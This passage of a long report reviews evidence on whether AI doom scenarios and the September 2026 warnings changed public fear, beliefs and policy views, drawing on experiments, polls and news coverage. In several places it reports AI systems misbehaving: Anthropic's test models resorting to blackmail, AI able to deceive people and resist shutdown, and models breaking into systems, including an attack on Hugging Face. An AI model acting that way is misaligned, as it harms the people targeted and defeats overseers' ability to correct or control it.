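Critics also say that human-like descriptions lead people to imagine abilities that AI doesn't have. Hou and colleagues mainly studied the effect of such descriptions. They wrote two versions of each neutral packet. In one, they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The alarming content of the Doomsday packet had much more effect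 than human-like wording did. However, the measures covered matters such as blame, jobs and control, and none tested what people think a language model can do today.

### Does alarm turn into support for new policies?

Fear sometimes increases support for regulating AI, but it isn't the only thing that matters. All three articles in Johanna's experiment increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences among the three were too small to be reliable. Fear made people more likely to support regulation, but so did believing that it would work, and the hopeful article was better at convincing them of that. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

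Warnings about ordinary harms can also change people's views of policy. In an American survey experiment in May 2024, 877 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to jobs, privacy, health care and education. Their support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of 1,330 people who read only a definition of AI, and their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. The article also lowered trust in science to solve problems. These effects are larger than the one Bingaman and colleagues found for a single sentence. But the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, so the remaining readers were probably more attentive than the public.

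The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a warning affects people more when it gives an earlier date. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date. People then estimated when machines would take over their own and others' jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

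The dates hardly changed people's expectations or their support for measures such as retraining and a basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, whereas most campaigners would expect a nearer date to cause more worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. In March 2024, a claim that machines would threaten most professions within two years may have sounded silly.

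The study was about jobs, so it isn't direct evidence of how people respond to a date for extinction. But it does weaken the assumption that readers adopt whatever year is in a scenario's title. Even people who see *AI 2027* misreported as a confident prediction may not believe it.

### One reading and an immediate questionnaire

Most of these experiments give people one text and ask for their opinions minutes later. None reports asking the same people again after a week or a month, so the results don't show how long the effects last or what years of warnings have done to people's views. People may forget a frightening article within days. Or small effects may build up when someone sees a similar headline every few days, a possibility that Hou and colleagues raise about human-like language.

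Demand effects are also a problem. They occur when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Someone who rates AI's effect on society, reads seven pages about catastrophe and then sees the same question again can easily guess the aim. The risk is greater at a public event where one of the researchers is the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure, and say that anonymous answers can reduce but not remove it.

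Participants are less likely to guess a study's purpose when they are randomly assigned to groups and answer only once, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, are also a poor explanation for findings of no change. People trying to please Menon and Zhang would presumably have reported more alarm when given the date 2026 than when given 2060. So the findings of little or no effect are somewhat more trustworthy than the rises in fear.

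*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study on other subjects, deals with this problem better. Participants wrote a story with an AI about how cuts to science funding, or a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, which also made clear what the researchers might want to hear. Another wrote with the same AI about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. If the personal story has more effect than both, the difference probably isn't due to participants guessing the study's purpose or enjoying the software.

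The personal stories made both dangers feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where it was not clearly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated. A vivid scenario can therefore make a danger feel personal without changing what people want done about it. It is unknown whether AI is more like satellites or science funding in this respect. In both groups, people who knew little about the subject were more easily moved, as were the newcomers at Harvard.

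### Has anyone measured what readers think AI can do now?

The table shows what each experiment asked about. "Future" includes both the chance of a catastrophe and what AI will be able to do.

| Experiment | Fear or worry | Present abilities | Future | Policy or priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Mixed with future ones | Yes | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues | No | Mixed with future ones | Yes | No |
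| Johanna | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bingaman and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Young and Carpenter | No | No | No | Yes |
| Menon and Zhang | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | Only which messages appeal |

The studies offer almost no data on what matters most to the critics, which is what people believe AI can do now. Hoes and Gilardi come closest, with a measure they call "capability", but their question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are harmless but those of 2040 will be deadly could give the same answer as someone who thinks ChatGPT could kill everyone tomorrow. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might be mixing up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about each.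 Those questions didn't separate the present from the future either, since the likelihood question asked about the next ten years.

Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether talking to AI "is or will soon be" an adequate substitute for human company. The first question is about the future and the second combines present and future, so neither separately measures what people think AI can do now. The Doomsday packet had no clear effect on the answers.

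The study's reading test gives weak evidence about whether readers came away with false beliefs. One of its nine questions asked how Anthropic had carried out the blackmail tests, and the correct answer was through artificial simulations. A reader who thought Claude had blackmailed a real executive would have had the kind of false belief that critics worry about. Of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet, 97 got at least seven questions right, so nearly all of them understood most of what they read. Some may still have missed that question, and the test came immediately after each article. Participants were also paid to read long extracts, which is a better way to learn the details than glancing at a headline.

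Trippenbach and colleagues repeat the critics' charge about Hollywood, writing that dramatisation fosters "a distorted understanding of actual capabilities". They cite earlier writers for this and didn't test it. The charge may be true, but these experiments neither support nor refute it.

A proper test of whether catastrophe scenarios mislead readers about what AI can do would need questions with correct answers. A researcher could ask readers whether any current AI system can book a flight unaided, copy itself to another company's computers or design a working virus, then compare their answers with what tests of those systems have found. The list would need to include some abilities that AI has and some that it lacks, because a warning might correct one mistake while causing another. *AI 2027* would suit this test because it moves from existing machines to imagined ones, and questioning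 readers a month later would show whether they can still tell the two apart.

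## What does the public think AI can do, and have the warnings changed it?

Pollsters have asked the general public factual questions about AI, but they have not asked them of people who had just read a catastrophe scenario. They ask far more often how worried people are. People can be unimpressed by AI and also frightened of it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) called AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory" in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column written during that September's warnings.

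### Does the public overestimate today's AI?

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of the AI company Anthropic mostly the same questions in August 2026. In one set of questions, people said when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

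The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff thought AI would by then be able to do the work that takes up 75% of their own working hours, while members of the public with jobs put the figure at 28%. The groups also differed on how much AI helps now. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI.

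The public didn't credit AI with more than Anthropic's staff did. Staff use some of the best models every day, so this is some evidence that scenarios haven't given the public an inflated idea of present machines. But Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the full report, explains that only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out, so the agreement is between Anthropic's staff and those Americans who had a view. The public sample also came from an online panel that people sign up for, so it misses anyone who doesn't use the internet.

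A survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested knowledge more directly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scored 2,000 American adults on 16 possible abilities. They said whether AI already had each ability, would get it within some number of years, or would never get it. Of these adults, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. Many knew that AI can translate and recommend films, and that it can't run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

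Critics of the scenarios complain of nearly the opposite. The survey's correct answer for deception and for resisting shutdown was "already can", so respondents could underestimate AI or be unsure on these items, but could not overestimate it. The abilities that feature most in catastrophe scenarios were among those the public was least likely to believe AI had. Some of the doubters had a reasonable case, however, because much of the evidence in 2025 came from artificial tests, like the ones in which Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail.

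Better-informed people were also more worried. Among high scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since people earned points for believing that AI can deceive and can resist shutdown, which are reasons to worry. But high scorers were also keener on some of the benefits, with 91% of them calling curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers, so low scorers may have had weaker opinions in general.

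Other surveys have found less knowledge. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and rewarded correct answers. They asked how language models such as ChatGPT work, and offered three choices: by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% of the control group chose prediction, the correct answer. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so many people seem to have had a wrong idea of how the models work rather than no idea.

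But knowing how a machine works isn't the same as knowing what it can do. People may expect too little of ChatGPT if they think it follows fixed rules, or too much if they think it copies the brain. Battiston and colleagues found a clearer overestimate when they asked people how many industrial robots their country has per 1,000 workers. Only about 12% came within five of the true number, and most guessed too high. That mistake is about the number of robots rather than their abilities, though it might make a scenario with a robot economy easier to believe.

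For *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, researchers led by a Rutgers University team asked 5,154 Americans in July 2026 to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. The average score was 48%, about what random guessing would give. Daily users scored 49%, which is not meaningfully better, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. These averages are evidence of confusion about AI, but they don't show whether people's errors exaggerated what it can do.

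### Did the September warnings change beliefs about ability?

The polling firm Morning Consult happened to ask the public the same questions before and after the warnings. It ran the public half of Anthropic's survey in mid-August, then surveyed another 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. In between, Jacob Coxon's resignation post and similar warnings dominated the news.

Public beliefs about what AI can do hardly changed. Park reports that the largest change was in the share of people expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which rose from 39% to 44%, so beliefs about what AI could already do changed by less than five points. Even the rise on the Nobel question has a more obvious explanation than the warnings. On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which gave people who heard about it a good reason to expect more discoveries.

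This is the most direct evidence available on whether warnings distort the public's view of what AI can do now, and it suggests that this burst of warnings had little or no such effect. But Morning Consult surveyed different people each time, so some could have become more impressed by AI while others became less so. The comparison also covers only five weeks, so it can't show what effect *The Terminator* has had over forty years.

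### How different questions can look like a surge in fear

Polls about extinction are easier to find than polls about what AI can do, and much easier to misread. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In mid-September, after the warnings, Politico published a poll of 2,064 adults, summarised in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

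| Poll | Published or taken | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune, for Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
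| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions in the last three rows are too different to show a trend, even though the figures nearly triple in four months. "Likely" refers only to probability, while "concerned" also reflects how bad an event would be, so a person who puts extinction at 2% could sensibly answer "very concerned". Quinnipiac's wording is also easy to agree with, since many things could potentially threaten human survival without being expected to end it. YouGov's March question didn't single out AI, and Jain's poll covered registered voters while the others covered adults in general.

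Poll results also depend on the cut-off. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. A headline writer could truthfully report 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on how many of these answers they counted.

Questions about policy have the same problem, because support for a halt looks much higher when people aren't offered a milder option. Politico's pollsters found that 48% supported pausing development and 31% supported continuing it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

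Comparisons within a single poll are safer. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. *AI 2027* and the Sable story are both about the second danger. Even after a month of warnings about rogue machines, most people worried more about human misuse. Those people may still be very afraid of autonomous AI, and CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

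People can also say that extinction is likely without giving it much thought. In Jain's poll, only 6% of respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name it. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is too strong, because a person can care about something without ranking it above prices or health care. But the combination of answers is odd, and it suggests that some people choose "likely" without holding the belief very firmly.

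### What do repeated questions show?

Pollsters have to repeat a question to find out whether opinion has changed, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share expecting more harm reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points since April 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern about AI causing human extinction rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but not among conservatives. TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* gives Pew Research Center figures on jobs, and the Rutgers researchers have repeatedly asked about anger.

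| Question | Source | Before 2026 | January to August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years? | TechSpot, from Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% (June) | – |
| Are you angry about AI? | Rutgers University | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July) | – |
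| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (liberals) | YouGov | 42% (2023) | – | 61% |
| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% (2023) | – | 44% |
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | Sacher and colleagues | – | 39% (August) | 44% |

Unease about AI has grown since 2024. Of the measures of unease here, only Quinnipiac's has readings from both shortly before and shortly after the September warnings, and its whole rise came before the warnings. The figure was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed.

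That is evidence against a large effect on people's general opinion of AI. It is much weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since a person who became terrified of superintelligence in September might still find ChatGPT useful. YouGov asked about extinction, but its two polls were three years apart, so a change between them could have come from the warnings of 2023, *AI 2027*, events in the weeks just before the second poll, or something else.

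### Why did unease grow?

Worry about work best fits the timing of the rise in Quinnipiac's figure between April 2025 and March 2026, when many people already feared for jobs. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Overall, 64% of people feared it, while 56% worried that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern has kept rising among the young, along with worry about losing jobs. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favourable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults, who had grown more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs.

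Fear for jobs isn't new, though. Two thirds of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed in late 2024 already thought AI would reduce employment. This fear also explains a worse opinion of AI in daily life more easily than it explains concern about the end of humanity.

Party politics must partly explain extinction fears, because liberals moved by 19 points and conservatives by one. The Rutgers surveys found a similar split over confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had that confidence. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had barely changed. Donald Trump, who has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction, became president between the two surveys, and it would be surprising if none of his supporters had followed his lead.

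The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. A study by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, and its demographic model explained only 8% of the variation. Majorities of both parties told the Rutgers researchers they wanted strict regulation.

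Politics explains who became afraid of AI better than it explains what they fear. Liberals may distrust AI because Trump supports it, but they must have got the idea that it could cause extinction from another source. Quite possibly, the warnings frightened liberals, while conservatives heard them and discounted them.

Personal experience of AI is a weaker explanation for the growth in fear. Use has grown quickly, from 50% of American adults in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers University. An earlier YouGov poll found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But early users probably followed AI news anyway. By 2026, daily users were about as worried about AI as everyone else, at 48% against 50%. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that only 18% of very liberal Americans used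 AI regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. If using AI made people fear extinction, fear should have grown among conservatives rather than liberals. Fear could instead have put some liberals off using AI.

Warnings and real incidents are the hardest causes to separate because they came at the same time. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins between late July and early September 2026, and people who warned of catastrophe cited such events. Someone who became more afraid after learning that an AI had hacked a company was responding to a fact about present machines, even if they heard it from a person predicting extinction. A poll that measures only how worried people are would count that person as frightened by a scenario.

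In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. Another 26% thought they say it to make their products seem more powerful or important.

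## How do films, journalists and AI companies present the scenarios?

Many people know the idea that AI might kill everyone from films, headlines and short videos, which seldom have room for probabilities and footnotes. They have never read *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### Killer robots and a pudgy cat

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity, and hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up against them. Of these eight themes,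 only the uprising closely resembles *AI 2027* or the Sable story.

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked people in Britain about all eight themes. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes worried people more than they excited them, so killer robots on screen can't be the whole explanation for public unease.

Stories also differ between countries. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts aggressive Western machines such as the Terminator with Japanese ones, which are more often friends or tools, like the cat Doraemon. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites Cave and colleagues' view that stories in the English-speaking West tend towards "utopian or dystopian extremes". It also cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents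 had seen none of several films about AI. People who see these films don't necessarily believe them, and in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, pictures of the Terminator had no clear effect on their own.

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) conclude that the dominant stories about AI "distract and mislead" the public. They interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought the best-known stories were either too hopeful or too frightening, and blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One scientist suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in any story and checking whether it still made sense.

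The interviews can't support that conclusion, because Chubb and colleagues asked experts how they thought films affected other people, rather than measuring the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study the stories themselves, and suggest that others test how common and accurate the stories are.

The experts' view of AI is also dated. One of them called the threat to jobs "absolute nonsense" because AI systems could do only narrow tasks and weren't flexible. That was a fair description of most AI in 2020, but it poorly predicted how AI would develop over the next six years. Another pointed out that HAL kills the crew because its instructions rank the mission above their lives, "an error of specification from a software standpoint". This is close to what researchers now mean by misalignment, so HAL, at least, illustrates the technical concern quite well.

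Critics can also mislead people about current AI systems. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) reasonably objects to talk of AI "deciding" or "lying" because such words draw attention away from the companies responsible. But Rehak also writes that language models can only mimic the style of their training texts, and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". A reader who believed this in 2025 would not have expected the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

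### How much of the news is about catastrophe?

Journalism is easier to study than the influence of films because researchers can count what journalists write. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024. They could download 42,853 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harms each one mentioned. The model found at least one in 16,312 articles, from 27 countries. The table shows how many of those articles mentioned each kind of harm. An article could mention several kinds.

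| Kind of harm | Share of articles that mention any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

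Only about 38% of the articles mentioned any harm, and fewer than 3% of all articles mentioned existential danger. This is good evidence that news about AI was not mostly about catastrophe, at least up to late 2024. Right-leaning outlets raised existential danger somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

The count is uncertain because GPT-4o's labels often differed from the human coders', though Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples the humans had found. If it missed 30% of the existential articles and made no false detections, the true share would be about 10% instead of 7%. The researchers also couldn't download most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. Counting topics also doesn't show whom journalists quoted or how prominently a story ran, and a front-page story about extinction may reach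 more people than many short items about privacy.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that the news emphasised social, economic and environmental risks. Outlets in Israel and India gave those risks much less attention than outlets in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Australia.

These counts help answer whether talk of extinction takes newspaper space from other harms, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments left open. It took up little space in Allaham and colleagues' sample. The critics have a better case on the environment, since journalists mentioned existential danger about four times as often as environmental harm, even though data centres were already using a lot of power and water. But this difference doesn't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of the environment. To show that, researchers would have to find that environmental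 coverage fell as extinction coverage rose.

The tone of news coverage of AI darkened after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) grouped words by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risky situation, and found that language about danger had become more common. The increase was unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. But the study counted "safe" as danger language, so an article praising a safe product could have added to the total. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining which ones. A reader can take that phrase to mean a biased hiring tool or the end of the world, so vague warnings may alarm readers more than they inform them.

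Older coverage was more positive. Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of the *New York Times* and, according to Kelley and colleagues, found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which also reviews the study, adds that worry about losing control of AI grew over the period, as did hopes for its use in health care.

### Coxon's thread and the week that followed

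These counts all end before September 2026. On the 8th of that month, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

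Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that this was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported both statements the next morning and explained that the figure was a personal estimate.

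Coxon soon appeared on television. He spoke to Anderson Cooper on 9 September, and TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed up his message as nothing to worry about "yet". CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reported another interview, in which he compared the development of AI to *The Terminator*. A viewer could easily take that comparison as a description of today's machines.

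*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, though, and one person can account for several. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the count at 169 million views by 13 September. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and had published a plan to keep building.

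Gary Marcus objected on 10 September that some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculation, and that the media too rarely separate the two. He also defended Coxon against false stories about his career and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. The thread itself is short enough to sort:

| Claim in Coxon's thread | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers express fear in private | Something he heard |
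| Many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake | His impression of colleagues |
| An AI attacked the company Hugging Face | A public fact, which OpenAI had disclosed in July |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | A prediction |
| Preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models | A judgement about policy |

Coxon is a good source on what his colleagues think. He doesn't describe any secret machine, and his predictions about future systems need the same support as anyone else's.

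Most reporters quoted him accurately, but headlines often blurred these differences. Fortune's headline described him as quitting "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", which suggests he had seen something frightening there. It also placed all three years at one company. The article itself correctly attributed his claims to him and reported no such discovery.

Other headlines and summaries left the dates unclear. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030. In the summary of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, people in the industry warn of extermination "within the decade", which could mean either. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger didn't say it was spread evenly, but a reader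 who applied his figure to Coxon's date would be adding a claim that neither man had made. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced the ten years with "soon".

By contrast, Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, explained in the first sentence that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. This prevents the mistake critics worry about most, which is thinking that the chatbot on your phone could kill you. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* jokingly compared the odds to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs, which at least gave readers a sense of how large 10% is.

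These few reports aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common such mistakes were, but they do suggest that Marcus's complaint applies more to headlines than to articles. Broadcasters have another problem, because a short clip leaves no room to sort claims. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), Marcus describes waiting to go on the BBC while it played clips of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders one after another. Marcus found none of the three credible, but he didn't blame the BBC, which had chosen newsworthy claims and invited him to rebut them.

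### Paid to explain the end of the world

Some people now earn all or part of their living by explaining AI danger online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced video makers. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

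Campaigners pay video makers because they already have audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science series, that got 1.8 million. Presenters don't always agree with the campaigns that sponsor them. *SciShow*'s presenter, Hank Green, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill us.

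Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, made a video about one of Anthropic's blackmail tests. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views. Someone who read only the title wouldn't learn that the test was artificial. Spartz has since moved towards stories of how AI might take over, because he thinks they stir "the most primal caveman emotion".

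Creators therefore face the same pressure as headline writers, and they also have sponsors who want to promote a cause. That doesn't make their videos false, and some explain how researchers measure AI progress or describe odd behaviour by existing systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives only view counts, which don't show what viewers learned.

### Does talk of doom sell AI?

AI companies have sometimes warned about their own products, and about a quarter of Americans in the September Politico poll suspected that such warnings were a sales pitch. Fortune notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus argues more broadly that a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time somebody screams that AI will kill us all.

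Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt", and there are good reasons to believe him. He was leaving the AI industry altogether, so he had no product to promote. He also wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press, which is the opposite of what they would do if they were exaggerating for publicity. Hubinger still works for Anthropic and may gain if it prospers, but he said publicly that the company isn't clearly on track to solve its most important safety problem, a claim few companies would use to promote themselves.

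Marcus himself thinks that at least some people at these companies are sincere. He and Coxon mostly disagree about whether the fear is justified and what effect it has. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Lennard wonders whether the warnings are hype to attract investment, but then sets motives aside and argues that, whatever executives believe, talk of extinction conveniently lets them avoid answering for present harms at a time when opposition to data centres and to AI in schools is growing.

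A warning can be sincere and still bring in money. A government that hears "this technology could kill everyone" may conclude that AI is dangerous, while an investor may conclude that it is powerful, and the speaker doesn't control which conclusion people act on. Marcus could therefore be right even if Coxon means what he says, and any profit Anthropic has made wouldn't show that Hubinger is lying.

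Anthropic's early funding is one fairly clear link between fear of AI and investment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company's founders pledged to be more careful than their rivals and received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Concern about danger probably helped Anthropic raise that money. But these investors already cared about the subject, so the example doesn't show that fear attracts ordinary investors.

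Some evidence counts against the claim that catastrophe talk works as advertising for AI companies. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings. Political groups with backing from OpenAI and Meta have attacked "doomers", and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory talk for a firebomb attack on Altman's home. If OpenAI's leaders thought such talk was good advertising, they would have little reason to fight it. Still, a company may like a reputation for power without wanting the regulation that comes with it, and Altman himself was among the executives who called for a slowdown that September.

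Marcus gives no figures that separate the effect of warnings from everything else that attracts investors. Investment and warnings have both grown since ChatGPT's release, but progress in AI could have caused both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue also gives investors a simpler reason to invest.

A fair test would compare what investors did after a warning with what they would otherwise have done. For companies on the stock market, economists estimate this with an "abnormal return":

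abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the wider market.

Suppose a chip maker's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% that the market moves. If the market rises 2% on the day of a warning, the shares would be expected to rise 3%. If they rise 4%, the abnormal return is 1%. Researchers would need to repeat this calculation for many warnings, and compare warnings by company executives with those by outsiders such as Yudkowsky, who has no AI product to sell.

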